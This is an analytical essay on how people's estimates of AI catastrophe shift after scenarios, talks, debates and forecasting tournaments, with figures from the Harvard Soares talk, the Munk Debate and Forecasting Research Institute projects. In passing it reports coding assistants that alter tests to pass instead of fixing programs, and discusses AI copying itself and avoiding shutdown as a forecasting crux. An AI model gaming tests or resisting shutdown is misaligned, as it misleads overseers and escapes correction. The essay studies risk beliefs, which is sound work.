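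A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how much people can overlook. They gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. When the researchers removed several major causes, that category should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Someone who has never considered how an AI company could lose control of its own system may likewise put the chance at 2% without counting most of the ways it could happen.

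### Telling correction from inflation

Suppose the reader who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% raises it to 7.5% after reading *AI 2027*. In the terms of support theory, she began with 1 unit of support for catastrophe and 49 against it, and the story raised the 1 to 4. But she has unpacked only the catastrophe side. If she then thinks through the ways things could go well, such as technical obstacles, a treaty or better methods of control, she might double the support on the other side to 98, and her estimate would fall to 3.9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fair test would also include scenarios in which catastrophe is avoided.

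*AI 2027* has two endings, one of them hopeful, that describe what could happen once superhuman AI exists. Both assume that it arrives by the end of 2027, and neither describes in detail how progress might stall. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, by contrast has five scenarios with two endings each. In one, AI companies run short of good training data, investors lose interest and AI becomes a useful but ordinary tool. Someone who reads all ten endings has less reason to assume that one will happen because she can picture it. But choosing which futures to include is also a judgement, and giving stalled progress as much space as an intelligence explosion could make a stall seem more likely than the evidence supports.

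A reader can also ask which parts of the story changed her mind. If she had never realised that a company might use AI to build its next AI, and she finds the reasons for expecting this convincing, she should probably raise her estimate. If the drones and the chemical spray changed her mind, she should probably lower it again, because those details can only make the exact story less probable.

Researchers could separate the two with an experiment on four groups. One would read the full race ending, one a dry outline with the same causes and reasons, one an equally vivid story in which AI turns out well, and one an unrelated text. Suppose their average estimates were 9%, 5%, 1% and 2%. The outline would account for three of the seven percentage points by which the race ending exceeded the unrelated text, and the storytelling for the other four. The vivid story about a good outcome would show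 whether storytelling can move estimates in either direction. If estimates fell back towards the outline's after a few weeks, or after readers wrote down reasons for the opposite outcome, that would suggest the story had inflated them. If they stayed up, readers might have learned something or might just have remembered the story.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of *AI 2027*, or of any scenario of similar length and detail. Such a test would be awkward to run because many participants would stop reading a 70-page text long before the end, and researchers would still have to include them in the analysis.

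The closest evidence on risk estimates concerns short arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls of around 570 people in total. Participants stated their p(doom), read one of eleven texts, including a control, and stated it again. In the first poll, they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, so a case for AI risk may not make people more worried. But arguments prompt readers to look for flaws in a way that stories do not. If a story works by being easy to imagine, it could raise estimates even where an argument does not.

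The nearest evidence on scenarios comes from a pilot with 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half of them first read a paragraph that cast them as the US president. Advisers tell the president that China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, that China will soon put it in charge of its military, and that the United States should strike at once. Participants decided whether to authorise the attack, and 38% did. Everyone estimated how likely four kinds of cooperation between the two countries were in the next 100 years:

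| Form of cooperation | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

A story about an approaching war made people more hopeful about agreement, perhaps because it reminded them how much both countries had to lose. The combined p-value was 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. But with about 21 people in each group, a single participant answering 100% instead of 10% would raise the group's average by more than four points, which is most of the difference in some rows. The four questions are also so closely related that a generally optimistic person would give high answers to all of them, so they provide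 much less evidence than four separate experiments.

The pilot also has limits as evidence about *AI 2027* that a larger sample would not fix. Participants had to make a decision in the scenario, while readers of *AI 2027* only read about other people's decisions. The participants also already knew a lot about AI. The control group read nothing, so a paragraph on any aspect of US-China relations might have had the same effect. The pilot also did not measure how likely participants thought AI was to cause a catastrophe.

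## A public talk on AI extinction at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, people at a Harvard book talk gave a risk estimate before and after hearing a case that advanced AI would kill everyone, whereas readers of *AI 2027* were not asked for one before they began. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist who helps run science education at Harvard, moderated the talk. Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

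### The talk and the survey

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35, and the last 13 went to the audience. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, describes his argument that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody knows how they work inside. Soares also argued that training gives a system drives that only roughly match what people want. He compared this to birth control, which lets people satisfy a drive that evolved for reproduction without having children. He also described coding assistants that are told to fix a faulty program and instead change the tests it fails. He wanted to halt work on superintelligence by controlling the necessary computing power, and thought this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

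Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that chatbots learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, but no opponent was on stage to defend the objections after Soares answered them.

The main question, taken from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, was how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. They also said how confident they were and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. Of about 180 people in the audience, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who completed both.

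They added an instruction to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers therefore measure the risk given little outside intervention, rather than the overall risk that p(doom) usually refers to. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 70% without government intervention and 10% with it, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is 40%. If the talk raises her 70% to 80% but also convinces her that intervention is 80% likely, her survey answer rises while her overall estimate falls to 24%.

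### Why the median jumped

Kestin and Soares calculated averages by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which they report as a rise from 50% to 70%. But 54 of the 89 people, or 61%, chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

The median of 89 answers is the 45th highest. At most 44 people chose 60% or more before the talk, and at least 45 did afterwards. A single person moving from 40–60% to 60–80% could have raised the median by 20 points, but would have raised the mean by only 0.2. The median also couldn't rise by less than 20 points, because respondents couldn't answer 55% or 65%.

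The mean is the better summary, but it is also rough, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. It also doesn't show how unevenly people reacted. The 29 who went up rose by more than 20 points on average, so at least some of them moved up more than one range.

Confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Almost everyone already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People who raised their risk estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs, but it is weak evidence because listeners swayed by a good speaker would also feel more confident.

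### Newcomers and the well-read

After the event, respondents said how much they had previously heard or read about the argument that advanced AI could be an existential risk. The more they had heard, the less likely they were to raise their estimates:

| Heard or read before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
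| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

Of the 16 people who had heard little or nothing before, 10 raised their estimates, including one who had heard nothing. Only seven of the 42 who had heard a great deal or called themselves experts did so. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It could explain the fall among experts, which comes from two people who each moved down by about one range.

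Familiarity seems to have had more effect on how many people changed their views than on how much they changed them. Nine newcomers went up, by about 20 points each. The 12 people who went up in the moderate group must have risen by at least 27 points on average, which is why the two groups' mean changes are so similar.

Kestin and Soares's measure of familiarity is weak because they asked about it only in the second survey, when people already knew how the talk had affected them. Someone who had read a few articles might answer "a moderate amount" if the talk told them nothing new, but "a little" if it surprised them. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if prior reading made no difference.

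Another experiment suggests that familiarity with the argument isn't the whole explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated nine statements about AI safety, read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings about technology, including a vivid scenario of the near future, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly but not significantly after the reading, and people reacted similarly to all four texts.

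Many of these experts were new to the argument. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself. If unfamiliarity alone made people persuadable, the reading should have changed their views. Perhaps their technical knowledge gave them objections that the Harvard newcomers lacked, or five minutes of reading may be less persuasive than an hour with a speaker. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

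### How much of the rise was persuasion?

Harvard (2026) advertised the talk under the book's full title, which ends *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Attendees put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke, while the median AI researcher had answered 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. Self-selection can't by itself explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later, but it limits whom the result applies to. A sceptical audience could have raised its estimates by more, but would have had less reason to trust the speaker.

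Some of the 40 people who completed only the first survey may have left because the talk didn't impress them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who completed the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The surveys were only an hour apart, so outside news is unlikely to have changed many answers. But there was no control group, so part of the rise could come from spending an hour thinking about extinction, or from the demand effect. The survey was anonymous, which Kestin and Soares say reduces but does not remove the social pressure to give higher answers. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk about his own book. That is no reason to doubt the figures, but he had an obvious interest in the outcome, and no independent researcher helped write up the results.

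Kestin and Soares support their conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which sounds overwhelming. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data would be under two hypotheses. Here the null hypothesis is that people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down. The alternative is that 29 in 35 of them go up, a proportion taken from the results:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

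A hypothesis chosen to fit the data after they are collected always fits at least as well as the null hypothesis. Even the two experts who lowered their answers give a ratio of 4 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that experts who change their answer always lower it. A fairer alternative hypothesis would treat every proportion from 0% to 100% as equally likely in advance. The overall ratio then falls to about 590 to 1, and the ratio for experts falls to 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

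Even 590 to 1 is strong evidence that more people went up than down. But the calculation ignores the 54 people who didn't move, and it can't distinguish persuasion from politeness, since both would shift answers in the same direction. The difference between newcomers and the well-read is harder to explain by politeness alone, because everyone in the hall faced the same pressure. Politeness could still contribute if people without firm views are more willing to give the answer a speaker wants.

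### When both sides argue

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, the audience heard arguments for and against the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then all four debated for about 40 minutes before closing statements.

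Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and 33% opposed it, and that 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The video ended with a result of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later published a final count of 64% to 36%, which a reader quoted under the post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as three points and names the sceptics as winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, puts their gain at four points, probably because of rounding. Either swing is small for this debate series, in which the median since 2008 has been about six points and the largest 28.

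Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote totals show only the net change. In an audience of 1,000, support would fall from 670 to 640 if 30 people switched to the sceptics, or if 200 did and 170 switched the other way. The Harvard survey avoids this problem by matching each person's two answers.

The three-point fall in support for the motion may only reflect who voted the second time. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people voted later by email, and von Wendt notes that outsiders don't know how many did. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents replied, support would fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought the real shift might have been larger, because a show of hands in the video looked almost like a tie.

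If the result is roughly right, the presence of opponents plausibly explains why the audience did not become more worried. In support theory's terms, Soares unpacked the ways AI could go wrong, while LeCun and Mitchell unpacked reasons to expect that it wouldn't. Listeners who might have accepted a warning from one eminent scientist also saw another reject it. The net change could be small even if people learned a good deal from both sides.

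The two events differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle this. They took place almost three years apart, with different speakers and audiences. The Toronto vote was also a much cruder measure. Someone who went from 80% to 55% might have voted yes both times, and someone else might have voted yes at 10% because he considered that high enough to count as a threat. The published result had no category for people without a view. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) studies 108 debates from Intelligence Squared, an American series that lets its audience vote "undecided" before and after each debate. In Toronto, that option would have shown whether newcomers were making up their minds while well-read people kept their views.

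### Whether such shifts last

Neither Kestin and Soares nor the Munk organisers appear to have surveyed their audiences again. The best evidence on how long persuasion by another person lasts comes from politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to champion debaters and professional canvassers. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

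In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded in proportion to the human persuaders' effect, about a third of a point would remain, and less than two points even at the top of the margin of error.

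Most people have some opinion on British policy debates to return to, which may not be true of extinction. An hour-long talk is also longer than the typical conversation in the experiments, which lasted 14 minutes. Some of the audience may have read the book afterward, though they may also have read its critics.

A later survey would also help test for a demand effect, in which people tell researchers what they want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain effects that last for months. If the Harvard newcomers still gave higher estimates in the autumn, politeness would be an unlikely reason. If their estimates had fallen back, they might have been polite in March or might have since forgotten the arguments.

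The estimates people gave before the talk hint that exposure to these arguments doesn't steadily raise estimates. The well-read attendees had already encountered the case for AI risk, many of them at length. If hearing it raises estimates permanently, they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the groups before the talk. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher than the well-read attendees'. The newcomers may have been unusually anxious, since they chose to attend a talk on extinction. Or the well-read may once have reacted the same way, then lowered their estimates as they heard objections.

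## Forecasters who spent months debating AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute paid people who disagreed about AI risk to exchange arguments for months, whereas the Harvard audience heard the case for AI risk for an hour. The institute did this first in a large tournament in 2022 and then in a smaller project in 2023. Most participants' views changed little.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again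 before submitting new individual forecasts.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, which works for questions about next year but not for extinction by 2100. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to collect a reward, and if it doesn't, most participants will still have died by then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. If forecasters can't confer and expect the others to think carefully, they have a reason to think carefully themselves. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for its long-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it also rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

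Reciprocal scoring can reward conformity, though. A participant who puts a risk at 10% but expects everyone else to say 1% earns most by predicting 1%. The tournament therefore asked people for their own estimates as well as their predictions of other people's. These were the median estimates for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
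| The same, caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figures for AI come from the AI specialists. Any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors counted as extinction, as Scott Alexander noted in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten.

The institute stresses that the two groups were furthest apart on AI. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost as large for nuclear war. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction caused by AI, and about seven times for extinction caused by nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause.

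### Why few minds changed

In the tournament's announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who remained were probably unusually interested in the subject or patient.

Several participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the original reasoning, and that their dozen teammates were mostly just anonymous usernames. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Time was also short. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but it had 59 questions, so someone who worked for 40 hours had about 40 minutes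 for each. One participant spent 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics.

Others doubted that the sceptics had heard the best case for AI risk. Alexander suggested many participants had barely encountered it before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. He admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped.

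Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that the participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views. This is easier to do when no result will arrive to prove them wrong. Two people who instead weigh evidence methodically and share what they know should move closer to agreement. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

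The overestimates suggest bias. But someone who thinks that only far more capable AI will be dangerous would also give unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The institute also found that the people best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, those who share that view will predict the typical answer well without special insight.

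### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt, designed partly to answer the complaints about the first. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

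The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 people whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

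The participants worked for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra preparation, including essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's position.

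The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

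The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, so the group did not move clearly in either direction. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Even the fall in the concerned group was mostly not a response to the sceptics. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. One of them went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no control group of worried experts who didn't take part during those two months, but such experts would have seen the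 same news.

Treating each group's final median as a weighted average of both groups' first medians, in log-odds, gives a rough measure of how much weight each side gave the other. The sceptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, which implies a weight of about 3% on the concerned group's first median. The concerned group moved from 25% to 20%, which implies about 5% on the sceptics'. In the pooled advice studies, the average weight on advice was 39%. On a plain percentage scale, the concerned group moved a fifth of the way towards the sceptics, who moved less than a thousandth of the way towards them. The figures for both groups are generous, because every change is counted as a response to the other side.

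The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and most had thought about the subject before. The stability of their views is therefore poor evidence of how ordinary readers would respond, but it fits *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which no self-described expert became more worried.

### What a crux is worth

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would greatly change their estimates. Most of the questions had to have an answer by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour on each of four.

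A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change a forecaster's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

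The value of the crux is the amount by which Alice expects its answer to reduce her uncertainty. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%. Using logarithms to base 10, the value of the crux is

H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.2173 to Alice. The crux is worth about 2% of that. Although small, this share is similar to those of the best cruxes the project found for the concerned group.

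Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each answer would narrow the gap between every possible pair of opponents. The best question was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The typical pair consisted of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

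| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance that METR would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Averaging their log-odds gives 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger reduction, 1.2 points or about 5%, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and apply the resulting percentage to the gap.

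If METR found these abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely more worried. Their disagreement is expected to narrow because METR might not find them, which would make Yael less worried.

The effect is small partly for mathematical reasons. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she should lower her estimate now. Weighted by her own probabilities, her two possible future estimates average 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks only because the combined forecast gives the alarming result a 22.2% chance, which is lower than her own forecast. A crux can be expected to close much of a gap only if two people disagree strongly about what will happen and at least one of them would change her estimate a lot after learning the result.

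Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher. The median sceptic said the METR result would raise her estimate to 1%, but gave that result only a 1% chance of happening. So the small expected effect doesn't mean that evidence could never persuade the sceptics. The researchers also didn't ask how estimates would change if several alarming events occurred together.

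For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would move to 1% if, by 2030, the typical superforecaster from the tournament put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would fall to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers, one of them Nate Soares, halved their own estimates. The median sceptic's estimate would not change if those researchers did so. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably be responding more to evidence than to pressure to conform, since people whose judgement they trust may have changed their minds because they learned something important.

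### What kept the two sides apart

Poor engagement is a less convincing explanation after the second project than it was after the tournament. Participants had moderators, regular calls and far fewer questions, and the sceptics in particular worked hard. However, the concerned group's 31 hours come to only about four a week, and the researchers wonder whether more time, or meeting in person, would have helped.

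There is also good evidence that the disagreement was not a simple misunderstanding. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and their summaries of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side had said for itself. Sceptics named "instrumental convergence" as one of the best arguments for concern, though many AI experts in Field's survey did not know what the term meant.

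The match wasn't perfect. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's opening point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. And someone can summarise an argument accurately without finding it persuasive.

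The two sides made different short-range forecasts, but these explain little of the gap. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet neither group's median forecast of existential catastrophe depended on whether this happened, or on whether the US economy grew faster.

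Long-range expectations explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected physical limits and a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable AI.

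When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, the groups almost agreed, with a median of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But this question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a future in which people rate their well-being below 4 out of 10, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the wider range of harms. A different question, limited to this century, suggests that a wider definition isn't enough by itself to produce agreement. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

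The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that extinction requires a long chain of things to go wrong, as in scenarios such as *AI 2027*. The concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. They argued that survival requires many things to go right. If experts of their choosing agreed on a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would drop from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would stay at 0.10%.

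Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments in general or only when they are about AI, which might be special pleading. The project didn't test that. Another thought the difference might come from the subject, since a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen. The first reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. That is a fair reason to discount the concerned group's estimates, but it doesn't establish whether 25% should become 10% or 0.1%.

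### Who represented the worried side

The concerned group came largely through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and in which many people work on AI risk. Its median of 25% is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe. The tournament had a milder version of this problem, since about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

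These ties could also make people reluctant to change their minds. One of the readers argued that people who work on AI safety may be among the most important in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This might help explain why the concerned group didn't lower its estimates further, but it can't explain why the sceptics hardly changed theirs. The institute also had a reason to recruit this way, because critics of the tournament had complained that nobody there could make the case for AI risk well, and this movement includes many of the people who can.

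Few opponents in other fields convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory. These scholars usually had new data to argue about because they had designed studies together, whereas Blake and Yael had to wait until 2030 for new data.

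Agreement on a probability may also matter less than it seems. Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high", so they should lead to the same policy response.

### What happened to the forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, counting forecasts for different dates separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is the probability each group had given to the progress that then occurred:

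| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts' greater accuracy on the four results is limited evidence that they were also closer to the truth about extinction, because one general improvement in language models lies behind all four. The experts also expected rapid change where it didn't come. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

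Across all 38 questions, the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about existential risk as the least accurate, so these scores give little help in deciding whose estimate of that risk to trust. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

Later forecasts were more accurate, at least over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most tests, though it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three, so the improvement doesn't show that forecasters had learned from the earlier mistakes.

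The institute does not appear to have asked the tournament's participants for their extinction estimates again since AI outpaced their forecasts, but its newer survey offers indirect evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer new questions. In spring 2026, 264 of the experts and superforecasters again forecast how important AI would be by 2040, about nine months after first doing so. The scale they used rates credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

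The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average forecast of AI's importance rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Superforecasters in the tournament had underestimated AI more than experts had, and those in this survey moved further, narrowing the gap with experts from 0.36 to 0.17 points. About three-quarters of the panellists stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Expecting AI to be important does not necessarily mean expecting it to be dangerous, and about 70% of superforecasters in the same survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

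The Forecasting Research Institute has published only one round of the panel's risk estimates, so they can't be used to tell whether the panel's views changed. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030 and 10% if it was rapid, meaning that AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Both figures are below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, when the question set no condition on the speed of progress. The two groups were made up of different experts, chosen in different ways, so the lower figures don't show that anyone became less worried.

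The experts' answers imply that learning AI is advancing faster than expected should raise their estimates. The sceptics of 2023 mostly said such news would change theirs very little. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, and progress in coding made no difference to the median. They said they would react more to AI that sought power, swung an election or killed people. If their answers were accurate, the Olympiad gold medal would have surprised them but not made them much more worried.

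## Earlier warnings about nuclear war and climate change

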